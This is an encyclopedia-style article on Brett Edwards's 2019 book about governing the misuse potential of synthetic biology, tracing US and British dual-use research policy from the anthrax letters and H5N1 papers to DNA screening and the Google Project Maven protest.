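# Brett Edwards's "Insecurity and Emerging Biotechnology: Governing Misuse Potential" (2019)

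## The book and the debate it entered

Brett Edwards's *Insecurity and Emerging Biotechnology: Governing Misuse Potential* is a 97-page academic book about how new fields of science become security concerns and why they are then hard to govern. Palgrave Macmillan published it under its Pivot imprint, as an e-book on 5 February 2019 and in hardcover on 22 February. "Misuse potential" refers to the possibility that someone will cause harm with research or technology made for legitimate purposes. The book's main case is synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and systems using engineering principles.

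Public debate about dangerous research tends to focus on what individual scientists should have foreseen and whether they should have stopped. Edwards objects that this focus is arbitrarily narrow and encourages people to accept the systems that fund, direct and oversee innovation without examining them. He thinks those systems raise the harder questions. CRASSH (2018), a humanities and social science centre at Cambridge, announced a talk on the same argument in December 2018 and described the work as a new "way in" to technology policy from critical and disarmament perspectives.

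Edwards divides the book into seven chapters, of which the fourth, fifth and sixth each take up one of three dilemmas:

1. Introduction
2. The Three Paradoxes of Innovation Security
3. Synthetic Biology as a Techno-Scientific Field of Security Concern
4. Synthetic Biology and the Dilemmas of Innovation
5. Synthetic Biology and the Dilemmas of Innovation Governance
6. Synthetic Biology and Dilemmas of Insecurity
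7. Conclusion

Edwards has a background in the natural and social sciences and a master's degree in biotechnological law and ethics. His doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *The Ethics and Governance of Dual-Use Synthetic Biology* (2014), compared the United States and Britain. His research at Bath covers the security implications of new biotechnology and the governance of biological and chemical weapons, including the international response to chemical attacks in Syria.

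### Dual-use, synthetic biology and securitization

The term "dual-use" predates the concern it now expresses. After the Second World War, governments encouraged exchange between military and civilian laboratories, mostly for economic reasons, and the term had little negative connotation. Arms controllers also used the term. A nuclear reactor can help produce electricity or weapons, so states licensed sales of such equipment and tried to harmonise their export controls. Edwards explains in the thesis that the two uses in this setting were peaceful and military, and that states gave far less thought to controlling civilian research.

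In the life sciences, the term "dual-use" has since widened to cover any research or technology that could benefit people but could also help someone cause harm, whether that person is a soldier, a terrorist or a criminal. This makes control much harder. Customs officers can stop a shipment of equipment, but they cannot stop a published finding from spreading abroad, and the researchers behind it may have no connection with weapons.

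Taken literally, the definition covers a great deal of biology. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, therefore uses a narrower category as well. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) defines dual-use research as research "with the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications". It defines dual-use research of concern, or DURC, as research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. Whether research counts as DURC depends largely on the word "directly", and the board's members later disagreed about whether a particular paper met that test. American policy relied on the category for over a decade. In July 2026 the White House replaced the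 last DURC policy with one that bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the government's health-preparedness office. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities.

Synthetic biology attracted this kind of attention because its supporters hoped to make biology easier to engineer. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) describe the resulting fear that, if the field "deskills" biology, people with less training might be able to misuse it for warfare or terrorism. They were reporting on a workshop at King's College London about whether such concerns were realistic or exaggerated. Both the fear and the supporters' hopes assume that engineering life will soon be easy, so anyone who doubts this has reason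 to discount both. In the book's third chapter, *Synthetic Biology as a Techno-Scientific Field of Security Concern* (2019), Edwards calls such an area a "techno-scientific field" and characterises it by hype, ambiguity, institution building and power struggles. He adds that such fields help to shape national approaches to security as well as being subject to them.

Securitization, a concept from security studies, is the political process through which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. Researchers who use the concept ask who called a technology dangerous, whom they persuaded and what measures followed, as well as how dangerous the technology is. This suited the question that Edwards says drew him to the subject as a doctoral student, which was why people were discussing some science and technology as dual-use and not the rest.

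### From the anthrax letters to an advisory board

In the autumn of 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. It makes sense that most accounts of the dual-use debate start with this attack, because bioterrorism quickly became a homeland security priority in the United States afterwards.

Several experiments, along with the anthrax letters, helped spread suspicion to ordinary published research. In 2001 researchers reported accidentally finding a way to make mousepox, a relative of smallpox, more virulent. A year later another team constructed poliovirus from genetic material ordered by post, and in 2005 a third reported recreating the influenza virus of 1918. The scientists had legitimate aims, but terrorists might learn from their papers how to obtain or alter a pathogen. In the thesis,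 Edwards lists further causes, including anxiety about new infectious diseases, the perceived weakness of international arms control and growing pressure on research funders to account for risk. He concludes that neither new fears nor new techniques are enough to explain the rise of the issue, and that the politics behind it were more complicated. This seems right, if only because the mousepox paper appeared before the anthrax letters and alarm about it grew after them.

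The most influential response came from scientists. A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, examined whether existing rules could prevent the destructive use of biotechnology. The National Academies had asked it to cover government laboratories, universities and industry, and to propose improvements that would still allow legitimate research. The council first released the committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), in October 2003, and it is usually known as the Fink report.

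The committee identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including work that would make an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine useless. It proposed that researchers obtain approval for such work from the Institutional Biosafety Committees, local panels that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions. The proposal had practical appeal because the panels existed and scientists were used to them. But it also gave panels set up to prevent accidents the different job of judging what someone hostile might do with the results.

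The Fink committee also wanted a national advisory board. The White House was receptive, and the president's science adviser, John Marburger, said that scientists could have done nothing more reassuring to the public, according to the Arms Control Association's *National Academy of Sciences Releases Key Report on Biomedical Research*. On 4 March 2004 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the creation of the NSABB. According to HHS (2004), the board would have up to 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, intelligence, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and non-voting members from at least 15 federal departments and agencies. HHS (2005) named the first 24 members on 29 June 2005, and they met the next day.

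Two features of the board's design are relevant to Edwards's argument. The board could advise on research that the federal government conducted or supported, but it had no power to enforce its advice. It was also managed by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, so the agency that paid for much of the work also ran the panel that advised on its dangers. Elias Zerhouni, then the NIH director, hoped the board would promote "a culture of responsibility among researchers". That aim is reasonable, but it places the burden on individual scientists, a way of thinking that Edwards would later criticise.

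### The avian influenza papers, 2011–2012

The board faced its hardest test in the autumn of 2011, over two unpublished papers on H5N1, a strain of avian influenza. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those with known infections had died. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had separately shown that modified H5N1 viruses could spread between mammals. This mattered to public health because nobody had known whether the virus could acquire that ability. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. NIH had funded both projects.

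The US government asked the NSABB to review the papers. The board unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would allow someone to repeat the work. HHS agreed and passed on this non-binding advice in December 2011. The official statements appear in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), together with an article in which board members defended their position. The members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the moment to the 1970s, when biologists paused some genetic engineering until they had agreed on safety guidelines, and to the choices nuclear physicists faced in the 1940s.

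The World Health Organization (WHO) also objected. In a statement on 30 December 2011, it expressed deep concern about misuse but insisted that properly controlled research should continue. It also raised a concern about fairness. The scientists had received their virus samples through a WHO network. Under a new agreement that took effect in May 2011 after years of difficult negotiation, countries share influenza viruses and receive a share of the benefits. WHO feared that the dispute could damage that agreement. On 20 January 2012, the scientists and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the most contentious experiments.

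In February WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the papers in full and in redacted form, under tight security, and concluded that redaction would not work. Nobody had a system for giving the missing details to the laboratories that needed them while keeping them from everyone else, and building one would take too long. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed, because the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication, after a further review of safety and security and an effort to explain the research to the public.

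The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions, and changed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after scientific clarifications. According to the NSABB, the majority now thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They saw clearer benefits for monitoring the virus in the wild, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be withholding useful health information. The minority thought the revised Fouchier paper was "immediately and directly enabling", and doubted that existing surveillance systems could make much use of the results.

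An outsider can't easily tell which side was right, because the papers had been revised and the board had also seen unpublished epidemiological data and received a classified briefing. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, accused NIH officials in a leaked letter of arranging a biased agenda and set of speakers to bring about the reversal. *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, reports both his charge and NIH's reply that it had sought the most rigorous scientific review. In April the government accepted the new advice. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) told the journals that the information had clear value for public health and noted that the Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work. Both papers appeared later that year.

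In the book's introduction, Edwards refers to this line of research as a case where the work of specific scientists became a "flash-point" for a much broader argument. The episode partly supports him. Officials and experts spent months on two manuscripts describing experiments already paid for with public money, and the board itself said that the time to deal with such problems was early in the research. On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy requiring regular review of federally funded work with certain dangerous pathogens. But the dispute was always about more than Fouchier and Kawaoka. WHO worried about virus sharing and the board about international cooperation, and both concerns involved the kind of institution that Edwards wants people to examine.

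### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), an international treaty opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. Whether work is banned depends heavily on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine, but the same work is illegal if the aim is a weapon. The BWC has no inspectors, and any inspectors would find that distinction hard to draw. In a December 2026 message to the treaty's members, reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance. It also lacks a permanent body to assess scientific developments and a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

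Much depends on what each government does at home because, as Edwards notes in the thesis, the BWC works mainly through national implementation. He also notes that by the mid-2000s observers were already contrasting American and European approaches to dual-use research. In Washington the subject was seen as a homeland security threat and was closely tied to heavy spending on biodefence, while the British government seemed to Edwards less active and comparatively calm.

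## What Edwards found in the United States and Britain, 2003–2014

Edwards's doctoral thesis, whose opening he later reused in the book, started from the contrast between alarm in Washington and calm in London. He asked how far the ideas, practices and politics of security explain the way each country governs the dual-use aspects of new science and technology. He expected American counter-terrorism and biodefence policy to make a large difference, but it made less than he expected, and by 2012 the two countries had left much the same problems unaddressed.

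The thesis covers 2003 to 2012 and concentrates on synthetic biology because no other new field had attracted so much dual-use concern. Edwards describes it as the first substantive comparison of British and American policy on such research. He read policy documents, attended scientific and policy meetings, and interviewed scientists, officials and people from industry, mostly without naming them. One scientist told him that the issue had "all been dealt with" in 2006 and ended the interview. Another, linked to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, spoke freely but would not let him record the conversation because he wanted to keep his job. Edwards tried to back up what people told him with public documents. These can confirm accounts of published proposals and open meetings but not of what governments were doing in secret, which matters for some of his conclusions.

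Edwards took his theory from securitization studies, which often look for the moment when an audience accepts that something is a threat and so permits measures that ordinary politics would not allow. He thought this put too much weight on one dramatic event and explained too little about where policies come from, so he added two models of policy-making. The linear model divides the process into stages, starting with recognising an issue and then drafting, adopting, carrying out and evaluating a policy. It is useful for sorting events but makes them look more orderly than they are. The political scientist John Kingdon's model has three largely separate streams: problems that people want solved, policies that experts have ready, and the political mood. A policy succeeds when the three meet, often because a determined advocate has been waiting for the chance.

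Edwards then distinguished two kinds of security politics. "Primary" securitization determines who will make policy on an issue and by what rules. "Secondary" securitization involves developing particular policies under those rules and putting them into practice. He used the distinction to explain how a group can win the right to make policy and still fail to produce any, as happened with the companies that make DNA.

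### Four domains of governance

Edwards argued that responsibility for dual-use research in both countries was spread over four "domains", each with its own laws, institutions and habits of reasoning, rather than concentrated in a single national project. He adapted the idea of domains from David Fidler and Lawrence Gostin's work on infectious disease.

| Domain | Main concern | United States | Britain |
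|---|---|---|---|
| New and emerging science and technology | Ethical and social questions, ideally before there are products | Social research at a federally funded centre; the NSABB | Social research within publicly funded networks |
| Biosafety | Accidents and escapes from laboratories | Guidelines tied to NIH money; local committees | Legal duties under a national regulator |
| Anti-terrorism | Access to dangerous pathogens and knowledge | New criminal laws and limits on who may hold pathogens | Tighter laboratory security; codes of conduct |
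| Public health | Detecting and responding to disease | Large and disputed biodefence research programme | "Resilience" through existing health and emergency services |

The two countries differed most in biosafety. American institutions had to follow the NIH guidelines to receive NIH money, but private companies that didn't receive it could ignore them. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, claimed that only 4 per cent of the institutions it contacted showed adequate public accountability for their biosafety reviews. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforced legal duties that covered employers generally, and officials trusted the system. A proposal to make biosafety bodies responsible for misuse as well was therefore contentious in the United States but almost unremarkable in Britain.

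The two countries also looked very different on paper in the remaining domains. The American biodefence programme paid for more laboratories to work on dangerous pathogens, and for people to search published research for possible threats. Critics feared accidents, leaks of expertise and defensive work that came too close to weapons development. Britain had no comparable programme. Its main research funders began asking applicants in 2005 to consider whether others might misuse their work, but Edwards found no public evidence that any applicant had changed a project as a result.

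### The United States

Edwards thinks the American government had its best opportunity to impose strict controls between 2002 and 2005, when the anthrax letters were still recent. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that build it to order, and in 2004 George Church, a prominent Harvard geneticist, proposed checking those orders against the sequences of dangerous pathogens. He also suggested tracking the materials for making DNA, much as governments track nuclear materials, with a role for the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. The government took no concrete action until 2007, which counts against the view that the Bush administration was always quick to impose security measures.

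Other scientists preferred to use their power as customers. Drew Endy, an engineer and one of the field's leaders, suggested in 2003 that academics press companies to screen DNA orders. In November 2005, days after *New Scientist* warned that terrorists might buy DNA by post, the magazine reported that Endy's laboratory would deal only with companies whose screening was open to inspection.

Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, tried to turn this idea into a rule for the whole field. He and his colleagues drafted resolutions for researchers to vote on at synthetic biology's second international conference, in 2006. Under the proposals, scientists would stop buying from companies that failed to adopt good screening by a set date. The wider package included a biosecurity hotline, teaching for students and contact with amateur biologists. The organisers withdrew the vote at the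 last moment. Some wanted more time, some feared a split, and activists led by the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, objected that the process was undemocratic. The announcement of a rival study funded by the Sloan Foundation had also made the vote less urgent.

Maurer was briefly responsible for social questions at SynBERC, the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, a collaboration between several American institutions. The National Science Foundation began funding it in the summer of 2006 and, partly because of fears about terrorism, required it to study the field's social implications. This was an early trial of "upstream engagement", which means dealing with such questions while scientists are still developing a technology. The trial went badly. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and the political scientist Kenneth Oye took over from Maurer. Rabinow lost his post in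 2010 after disagreements about the purpose of the work, and Endy replaced him. The foundation's stated reason was that Rabinow's group had paid too little attention to "biorisks". Rabinow and his colleagues complained that the scientists kept questions of misuse outside the research.

Meanwhile the NSABB, the board that grew out of the Fink report, had formed a working group on synthetic genomics, the construction of long stretches of DNA. American controls depended on knowing who held certain dangerous pathogens, and the new DNA companies often worked outside the biosafety rules for NIH-funded laboratories. In 2006 the group asked the government to explain to companies and researchers what the law already required of them. It also wanted common screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that met them. It rejected several stronger measures, including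 limits on access to genetic sequences, monitoring of equipment sales and tracking of trained researchers. Its members thought these would be unworkable, ineffective or too damaging to science.

Edwards suspects that political feasibility also influenced them. In 2007 a White House official told the group that regulation did not fit the thinking there. The board could do little to change minds because it had a budget of about $541,000 a year and no independent full-time staff.

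Michele Garfinkel, Drew Endy, Gerald Epstein and Robert Friedman published the Sloan-funded study in 2007 as *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*. They spent 20 months on it, with a panel of twelve experts, six commissioned papers and three invitation-only meetings, and Edwards considers it the most substantial public investigation of the field's dual-use implications. But they assumed that the scientist in charge of a project, with help from a local biosafety committee, was best placed to notice and manage its dangers. A local committee can ask whether an experiment looks dangerous, but it is much less able to judge what a government might do with a whole line of research years later. They left that kind of question out of the study.

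The NSABB's working group drew heavily on the Sloan study when it reviewed synthetic biology more widely. In 2010 it concluded that the oversight system the board had already proposed could cope with the field. It noted difficulties, including engineers without biosafety training, amateurs working outside institutions and the speed of technical change, and it recommended outreach and federal monitoring of new developments. Edwards finds the main conclusion unsurprising, since both groups had defined the problem as something local review could catch. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that a broader search would have found anything urgent. The same year, the president's bioethics commission called for regular reviews as the science developed but saw no need for new regulation, and the only kind of misuse it discussed was bioterrorism.

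Screening made more progress, largely because companies wanted it. Some worried that they might be unknowingly breaking laws on dangerous pathogens. They also wanted a say in future rules, and hoped that responsible behaviour would attract customers and government money. One group, in which American firms were prominent, published a proposal in 2007 but faded when it didn't get funding. A European association then developed a scheme that included checks by a human expert. Geneart and DNA2.0 responded in 2009 with a counterproposal, which failed within weeks. They then joined other large suppliers in a plan much closer to the European one. In Edwards's terms, the 2007 group had succeeded at primary securitization, because everyone now accepted industry as a maker of security policy, but had failed at secondary securitization.

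HHS published voluntary federal guidance in 2010. It applied only to double-stranded DNA, and some critics thought it weaker than the companies' own standards. Edwards attributes this caution to the fact that HHS led the work, since the department funded much of the country's public health and biodefence research and did not want to slow it down. Most of the industry had by then signed up to one of two competing standards, but he knew of no systematic independent study of whether companies followed them.

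### Britain

Concern about the misuse of synthetic biology reached Britain before much of the science did. A European Commission expert group discussed misuse in 2005, when Europe barely had a synthetic biology community, and took its scenarios from the United States. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public funder, then commissioned a study from Andrew Balmer and Paul Martin at the University of Nottingham. In 2008 they identified terrorism, state weapons and "biohacking" as the main concerns, and called for a thorough review of existing controls before the field produced applications. Edwards found no substantial promise of money or institutional support for the work this review would require.

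The government had already faced a small scandal in 2006, when a *Guardian* journalist ordered an altered fragment of smallpox virus DNA and a British company sent it to a private address in London. Officials from several departments met to discuss the problem. They considered only what small terrorist groups might do in the near future, and concentrated on short pieces of DNA instead of the longer products that new companies were starting to sell. They decided that existing arrangements were adequate and asked key organisations to alert the government to any major change in the technology, but gave no one a formal process for finding such changes.

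Other parts of government also did little. The HSE wrote a short paper on synthetic biology in 2007 that did not address misuse, and the Ministry of Defence dropped an investigation it had agreed to in 2006. The National Counter Terrorism Security Office, a police body, did not begin seriously considering education for life scientists outside military laboratories until 2012.

Several European companies filled some of the gap by founding the Industry Association of Synthetic Biology in 2007, partly because they remembered public hostility to genetically modified crops. The association, whose scheme had unsettled American suppliers, planned to harmonise screening, help build a database of genes that make pathogens harmful and publish its members' practices. But five or six people ran it in their spare time on about €10,000 a year, and progress was slow. Edwards says that government departments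 sometimes used its existence as a reason not to act themselves. Britain had only a handful of suppliers, and no public figures showed how many screened orders.

Scientists were mostly left to oversee their own research. The BBSRC led the funding of seven synthetic biology networks, required their members to consider ethical, legal and social issues, and said it was confident that they would. Edwards and his supervisor, Alexander Kelle, found that the networks had done very little about dual-use education. When Edwards pressed one leading researcher on how to identify dual-use risks, the researcher replied, "I find it very very hard to couch these questions." Some of the social scientists in the networks had other priorities. Claire Marris and Nikolas Rose argued in 2012 that talk of misuse was "speculative ethics" that distracted from what synthetic biologists were actually doing and whether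 the public would benefit.

By that year British institutions had received about £25 million for synthetic biology, and official plans promised a robust regulatory system that would take dual use into account. Edwards doubted that the system would appear soon, given how slowly everyone had moved on the narrower problem of DNA orders.

### What the comparison showed

People in both countries imagined similar kinds of misuse, including terrorism, careless laboratory work, illegal drug production, student pranks and secret state programmes, but they acted on very few of them. Edwards's main finding is that existing laboratory safety and security rules largely determined which concerns were treated as problems. Policy-makers tended to start with a cheap, available solution and then define the danger to fit it. Screening suited them because it was narrow and caused little disruption.

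The comparison strengthens this argument. Americans argued over their biosafety committees while the British trusted their regulator, yet both countries came to rely on local review of individual projects, so public confidence can't be the whole explanation. It seems to matter more that each country had a system in place, and that addressing any concern outside that system would have required new institutions and money.

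Edwards also rejects the common choice between "top-down" regulation by the state and "bottom-up" control by scientists. American companies and researchers acted partly because they feared government regulation. They offered the government an easier option, which allowed it to avoid regulating. Voluntary schemes also needed public money and official approval to last. Edwards leaves open whether Washington could have imposed rules in 2006 if industry and academics had not acted first, and his evidence is probably not enough to answer that question.

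Edwards was most surprised by how little anyone said about misuse by states. Both governments mentioned synthetic biology in their submissions to the BWC, and both had military agencies funding research in the field. Yet he found no significant public process in either country for dealing with the possibility that a state would use synthetic biology to develop weapons. He does not suggest that the known military projects were offensive. Most concerned materials, medicine or basic tools. He feared that later programmes might be more aggressive, or that other states would suspect they were and lose faith in the ban on biological weapons.

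Edwards's reliance on public evidence is a limitation. One leading synthetic biologist told him he would never learn what was happening in the United States, because so much of it was classified. Officials may have discussed state programmes at length in private, but that would do little to reassure the other members of a treaty without inspectors.

### Anxieties and tacit knowledge

Edwards (2014), in *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, distinguished risks from "anxieties", which helps explain why policy had become so narrow. He argued that many of the wider worries about synthetic biology, such as the spread of powerful tools and the possibility that biology will require less training, are anxieties because discussion of them is largely speculative. Nobody has enough information to weigh the likely harms against the benefits, and people disagree about which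 values should come first.

Edwards still thought that some misuse scenarios deserved serious attention, and that the institutions able to give it were weak. Governments had shown little interest in passing laws aimed specifically at dual-use synthetic biology, and often no institution was clearly responsible for the subject. Nobody had funded a nationwide study of how laboratories handled it in practice. Edwards contrasted this with the German Ethics Council's proposal that May for a legal definition of DURC and a central committee to which scientists would have to report before starting certain kinds of work. Most other countries had a patchwork of voluntary measures. He wrote that "our capacity to imagine misuse scenarios is boundless", while the capacity to deal with the more serious ones remained limited.

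Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, whose King's College workshop had examined fears about deskilling, thought the scenarios themselves rested on a mistake. In an earlier paper they had criticised five "myths" about synthetic biology and biological weapons, meaning assumptions that people repeated as too obvious to need evidence, though they granted that each contained some truth. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014), they developed the criticism and concluded that the usual concerns were "misplaced" as well as exaggerated.

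Their central example is tacit knowledge, the skill that scientists acquire through practice and by working with experienced colleagues, and can't get from papers alone. Weapons programmes also need different teams to cooperate at each stage, from research to production and testing, and historical studies describe how such organisational demands held back the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes. If this is right, published findings and purchased DNA are a smaller part of the danger than policy-makers assume.

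Marris and colleagues searched the literature from 1999 onwards and found that the term "tacit knowledge" did not appear in the Fink report, the Sloan report, the NSABB's 2010 report or the bioethics commission's report. They believe that institutions ignore the idea because it is uncomfortable both for supporters of synthetic biology, who promise to make craft skills less necessary, and for biosecurity organisations, which need a threat to manage. The omission is easier to establish than the motive, which they infer largely from years of taking part in meetings. They also quote a serious counterargument from another article, that synthetic biology is a well-funded attempt to remove the need for tacit knowledge, so the barrier may not last. How much weight to give the barrier depends on whether that attempt succeeds.

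Edwards shares much of this outlook. He also thinks that institutions choose which dangers to recognize, and that policy focuses too much on individual scientists and single pieces of research. His article borrows the phrase "speculative ethics" from Marris and Rose. His thesis had treated their view as one reason British researchers neglected the subject. He uses the phrase to ask for better evidence about what laboratories do, but he still wants institutions that can look ahead.

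The need for tacit knowledge is also a greater obstacle to a small group of amateurs than to a government with trained staff, money and time, although governments have struggled too. This gives some support to Edwards's complaint about priorities, since American and British policy concentrated on terrorists and did much less about states.

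## The argument of the 2019 book

Edwards begins the book with computer programmers. In late 2017 Google started work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to label buildings and other objects in footage from military drones. Analysts were struggling to sort through the volume of footage, and the Pentagon was still learning how to buy AI. A colonel on the project said in July 2017 that it had about 36 months to explore how best to work with industry.

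Many Google staff objected after the news site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018. Thousands signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and to promise never to build "warfare technology". Edwards dates this letter to April 2017, a year too early. Google's work began in late 2017, according to The Intercept (2019), and *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on 4 April 2018 that the letter was circulating inside the company with more than 3,100 signatures.

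By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning in protest, according to Fortune (2018). On 1 June executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, though The Intercept (2018) reported that they had not ruled out other military work on AI. Google then published principles in which it promised not to work on weapons directed at people, or on anything that would break widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also said it would avoid technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

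### Company principles and individual conscience

Edwards calls the promise about overall harm admirable but only an aspiration. People still disagree about the social effects of cars, plastics and nuclear weapons, despite decades of evidence. A company considering a new technology has far less evidence, and under its own principles it makes the judgment itself. The debate then narrows to what the company could foresee and how it weighs those effects. Nobody has to ask why the government wanted the technology or who will check how officials use it.

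Edwards finds the same weakness in the case for cooperating. During the dispute, an article in *Nature* urged American AI researchers to keep working with the military. Its author argued that the United States was competing with Russia and China, and that civilian research would be used in weapons whatever researchers decided. The makers of cheap remote-controlled drones, for example, had not expected them to be used on battlefields. The author concluded that researchers should consider each military proposal separately and oppose any that were unethical or stupid. This advice is very different from that in the protesters' letter, but it also leaves the decision to researchers. A programmer who is happy to do military work still has to guess how the state, or someone else, will later use it.

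Edwards expected competition to provide the Pentagon with a supplier, and it did. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had accepted contracts allowing the military to use their technology for any lawful purpose. Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against their company's deal, and the number later grew to about a thousand, but management did not give way. When Anthropic refused similar terms, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months, and Anthropic went to court.

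Google's written promises did not last either. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that in February 2025 Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, including the clause on overall harm that Edwards quotes. Google had made an earlier, stricter promise when it bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, under an agreement that ruled out any military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology. DeepMind now builds the Gemini models that the 2026 contract covers.

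The 2018 protest did end Google's part in Maven, and it produced promises that stood for more than six years. Some biosecurity specialists would like to rely on scientists more. In the Future of Life Institute's *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare* (2018), Piers Millett objects that people have traditionally treated scientists as part of the problem, and wants to empower them to identify risks and start the discussion. Edwards could accept most of this, but he questions what happens after scientists raise the alarm if the research's funders can carry on without them.

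Edwards introduces Clara Immerwahr through the same protest. One departing engineer started a petition to name a Google conference room after her, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in The Loop's *Google, the Pentagon, and weaponized AI* (2018). Immerwahr was a German chemist married to Fritz Haber, who found a way to make ammonia from its elements and later organised the first chlorine gas attack at Ypres. She killed herself on 1 May 1915, about a week after the attack. Edwards writes that she did so after an argument with Haber about his role in chemical warfare, and notes that people have retold the story in several ways. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* states only that Haber's work is believed to be the reason for her death.

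Edwards is interested in how readily people tell stories about scientists who have risked a great deal on principle, though he does not question those scientists' courage. Scientists campaigned against nuclear weapons, for biological and chemical disarmament, and against Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. He attributes the appeal of such stories partly to the individualism of Western ethics and partly to the way ownership rights tie an invention to its inventor. Scientists are also often the first to promote a technology, and they occasionally lead calls to control it. Their biographies become heroic epics or warnings about hubris, in which one person's choice matters a great deal. Edwards doesn't spell out the limits of Immerwahr's example, but her death did not end Germany's use of gas, because a government at war wanted the weapon.

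### A field with four descriptions

Edwards needs to cover more than the innovators, so in the third chapter he describes synthetic biology as a disciplinary paradigm, an emerging academic community, a national scientific project and a field of national and international security concern.

Synthetic biology is a disciplinary paradigm in the sense that its researchers share an engineering approach to biology. This approach covers very different kinds of work. Edwards's thesis had listed five sub-fields, including DNA circuits, simple artificial cells and engineered communities of microbes, and a worry about one may not apply to the others. Synthetic biology is also an academic community of people who hold conferences, train students and argue about what the field stands for. It is a national project when governments fund it in the hope of new industries or other advantages, and officials who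 have committed money to a field may be slow to look for its dangers. It is a security concern for those who worry about terrorism or weapons programmes.

Keeping these descriptions separate is useful because they involve different people. For example, a code of conduct might change how the academic community behaves, but it has little influence over a ministry deciding which research to fund. The descriptions also conflict, because the promises that attract money to a national project make its misuse sound more frightening. Edwards adds that people question the purposes of innovation much more readily in new fields than in established ones, partly because the new fields seem so novel.

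The chapter's central claim is that synthetic biology and national security influence each other. The National Science Foundation's demands on SynBERC are enough to show security politics affecting the field. The best evidence of influence in the other direction is DNA screening, where Edwards found in his thesis that companies helped shape the government's response.

Screening is a small part of national security, however, and a government that adopts an industry's checks has not changed its whole approach. It would be stronger evidence if the promise of a new field had changed what a state thought it needed for its defence. This may well be happening. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, openly invests in biotechnology. But the investment alone doesn't show whether synthetic biology changed the military's aims or only offered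 new ways to pursue old ones.

### The three dilemmas

Edwards next divides the problem of control into three dilemmas: one for innovators, one for the societies that depend on innovation, and one for states dealing with each other. A search found no public text or abstract of chapter 2, "The Three Paradoxes of Innovation Security", or of the concluding chapter 7, so it is unclear how the paradoxes relate to the dilemmas.

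The dilemma of innovation concerns the people who create a technology and those who make its creation possible, such as funders and universities. They seem to have a duty to develop things that could do good and a duty to avoid giving someone the means to do harm. New communities of innovators try to settle such questions by agreeing on ethical norms. Edwards (2019), in *Synthetic Biology and the Dilemmas of Innovation*, says this is particularly hard in fields like synthetic biology, because people inside and outside the community often have competing visions of it. A young community has to work out its values while presenting them to the world.

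The abandoned 2006 vote on boycotting DNA suppliers that did not screen their orders shows both difficulties. The community had not agreed on a norm, and critics such as the ETC Group did not accept its right to set one. A successful vote would have solved only the first problem.

Governments, and the societies they act for, face the dilemma of innovation governance. They look to innovation for security, but the work of the laboratories, companies and funding bodies they maintain for this purpose can also make them less secure. They are under pressure both to exploit new technology and to be cautious with it, and countries manage this conflict in different ways. Edwards (2019), in *Synthetic Biology and the Dilemmas of Innovation Governance*, argues that synthetic biology makes the conflict worse by raising questions that go beyond existing expert knowledge and risk management systems.

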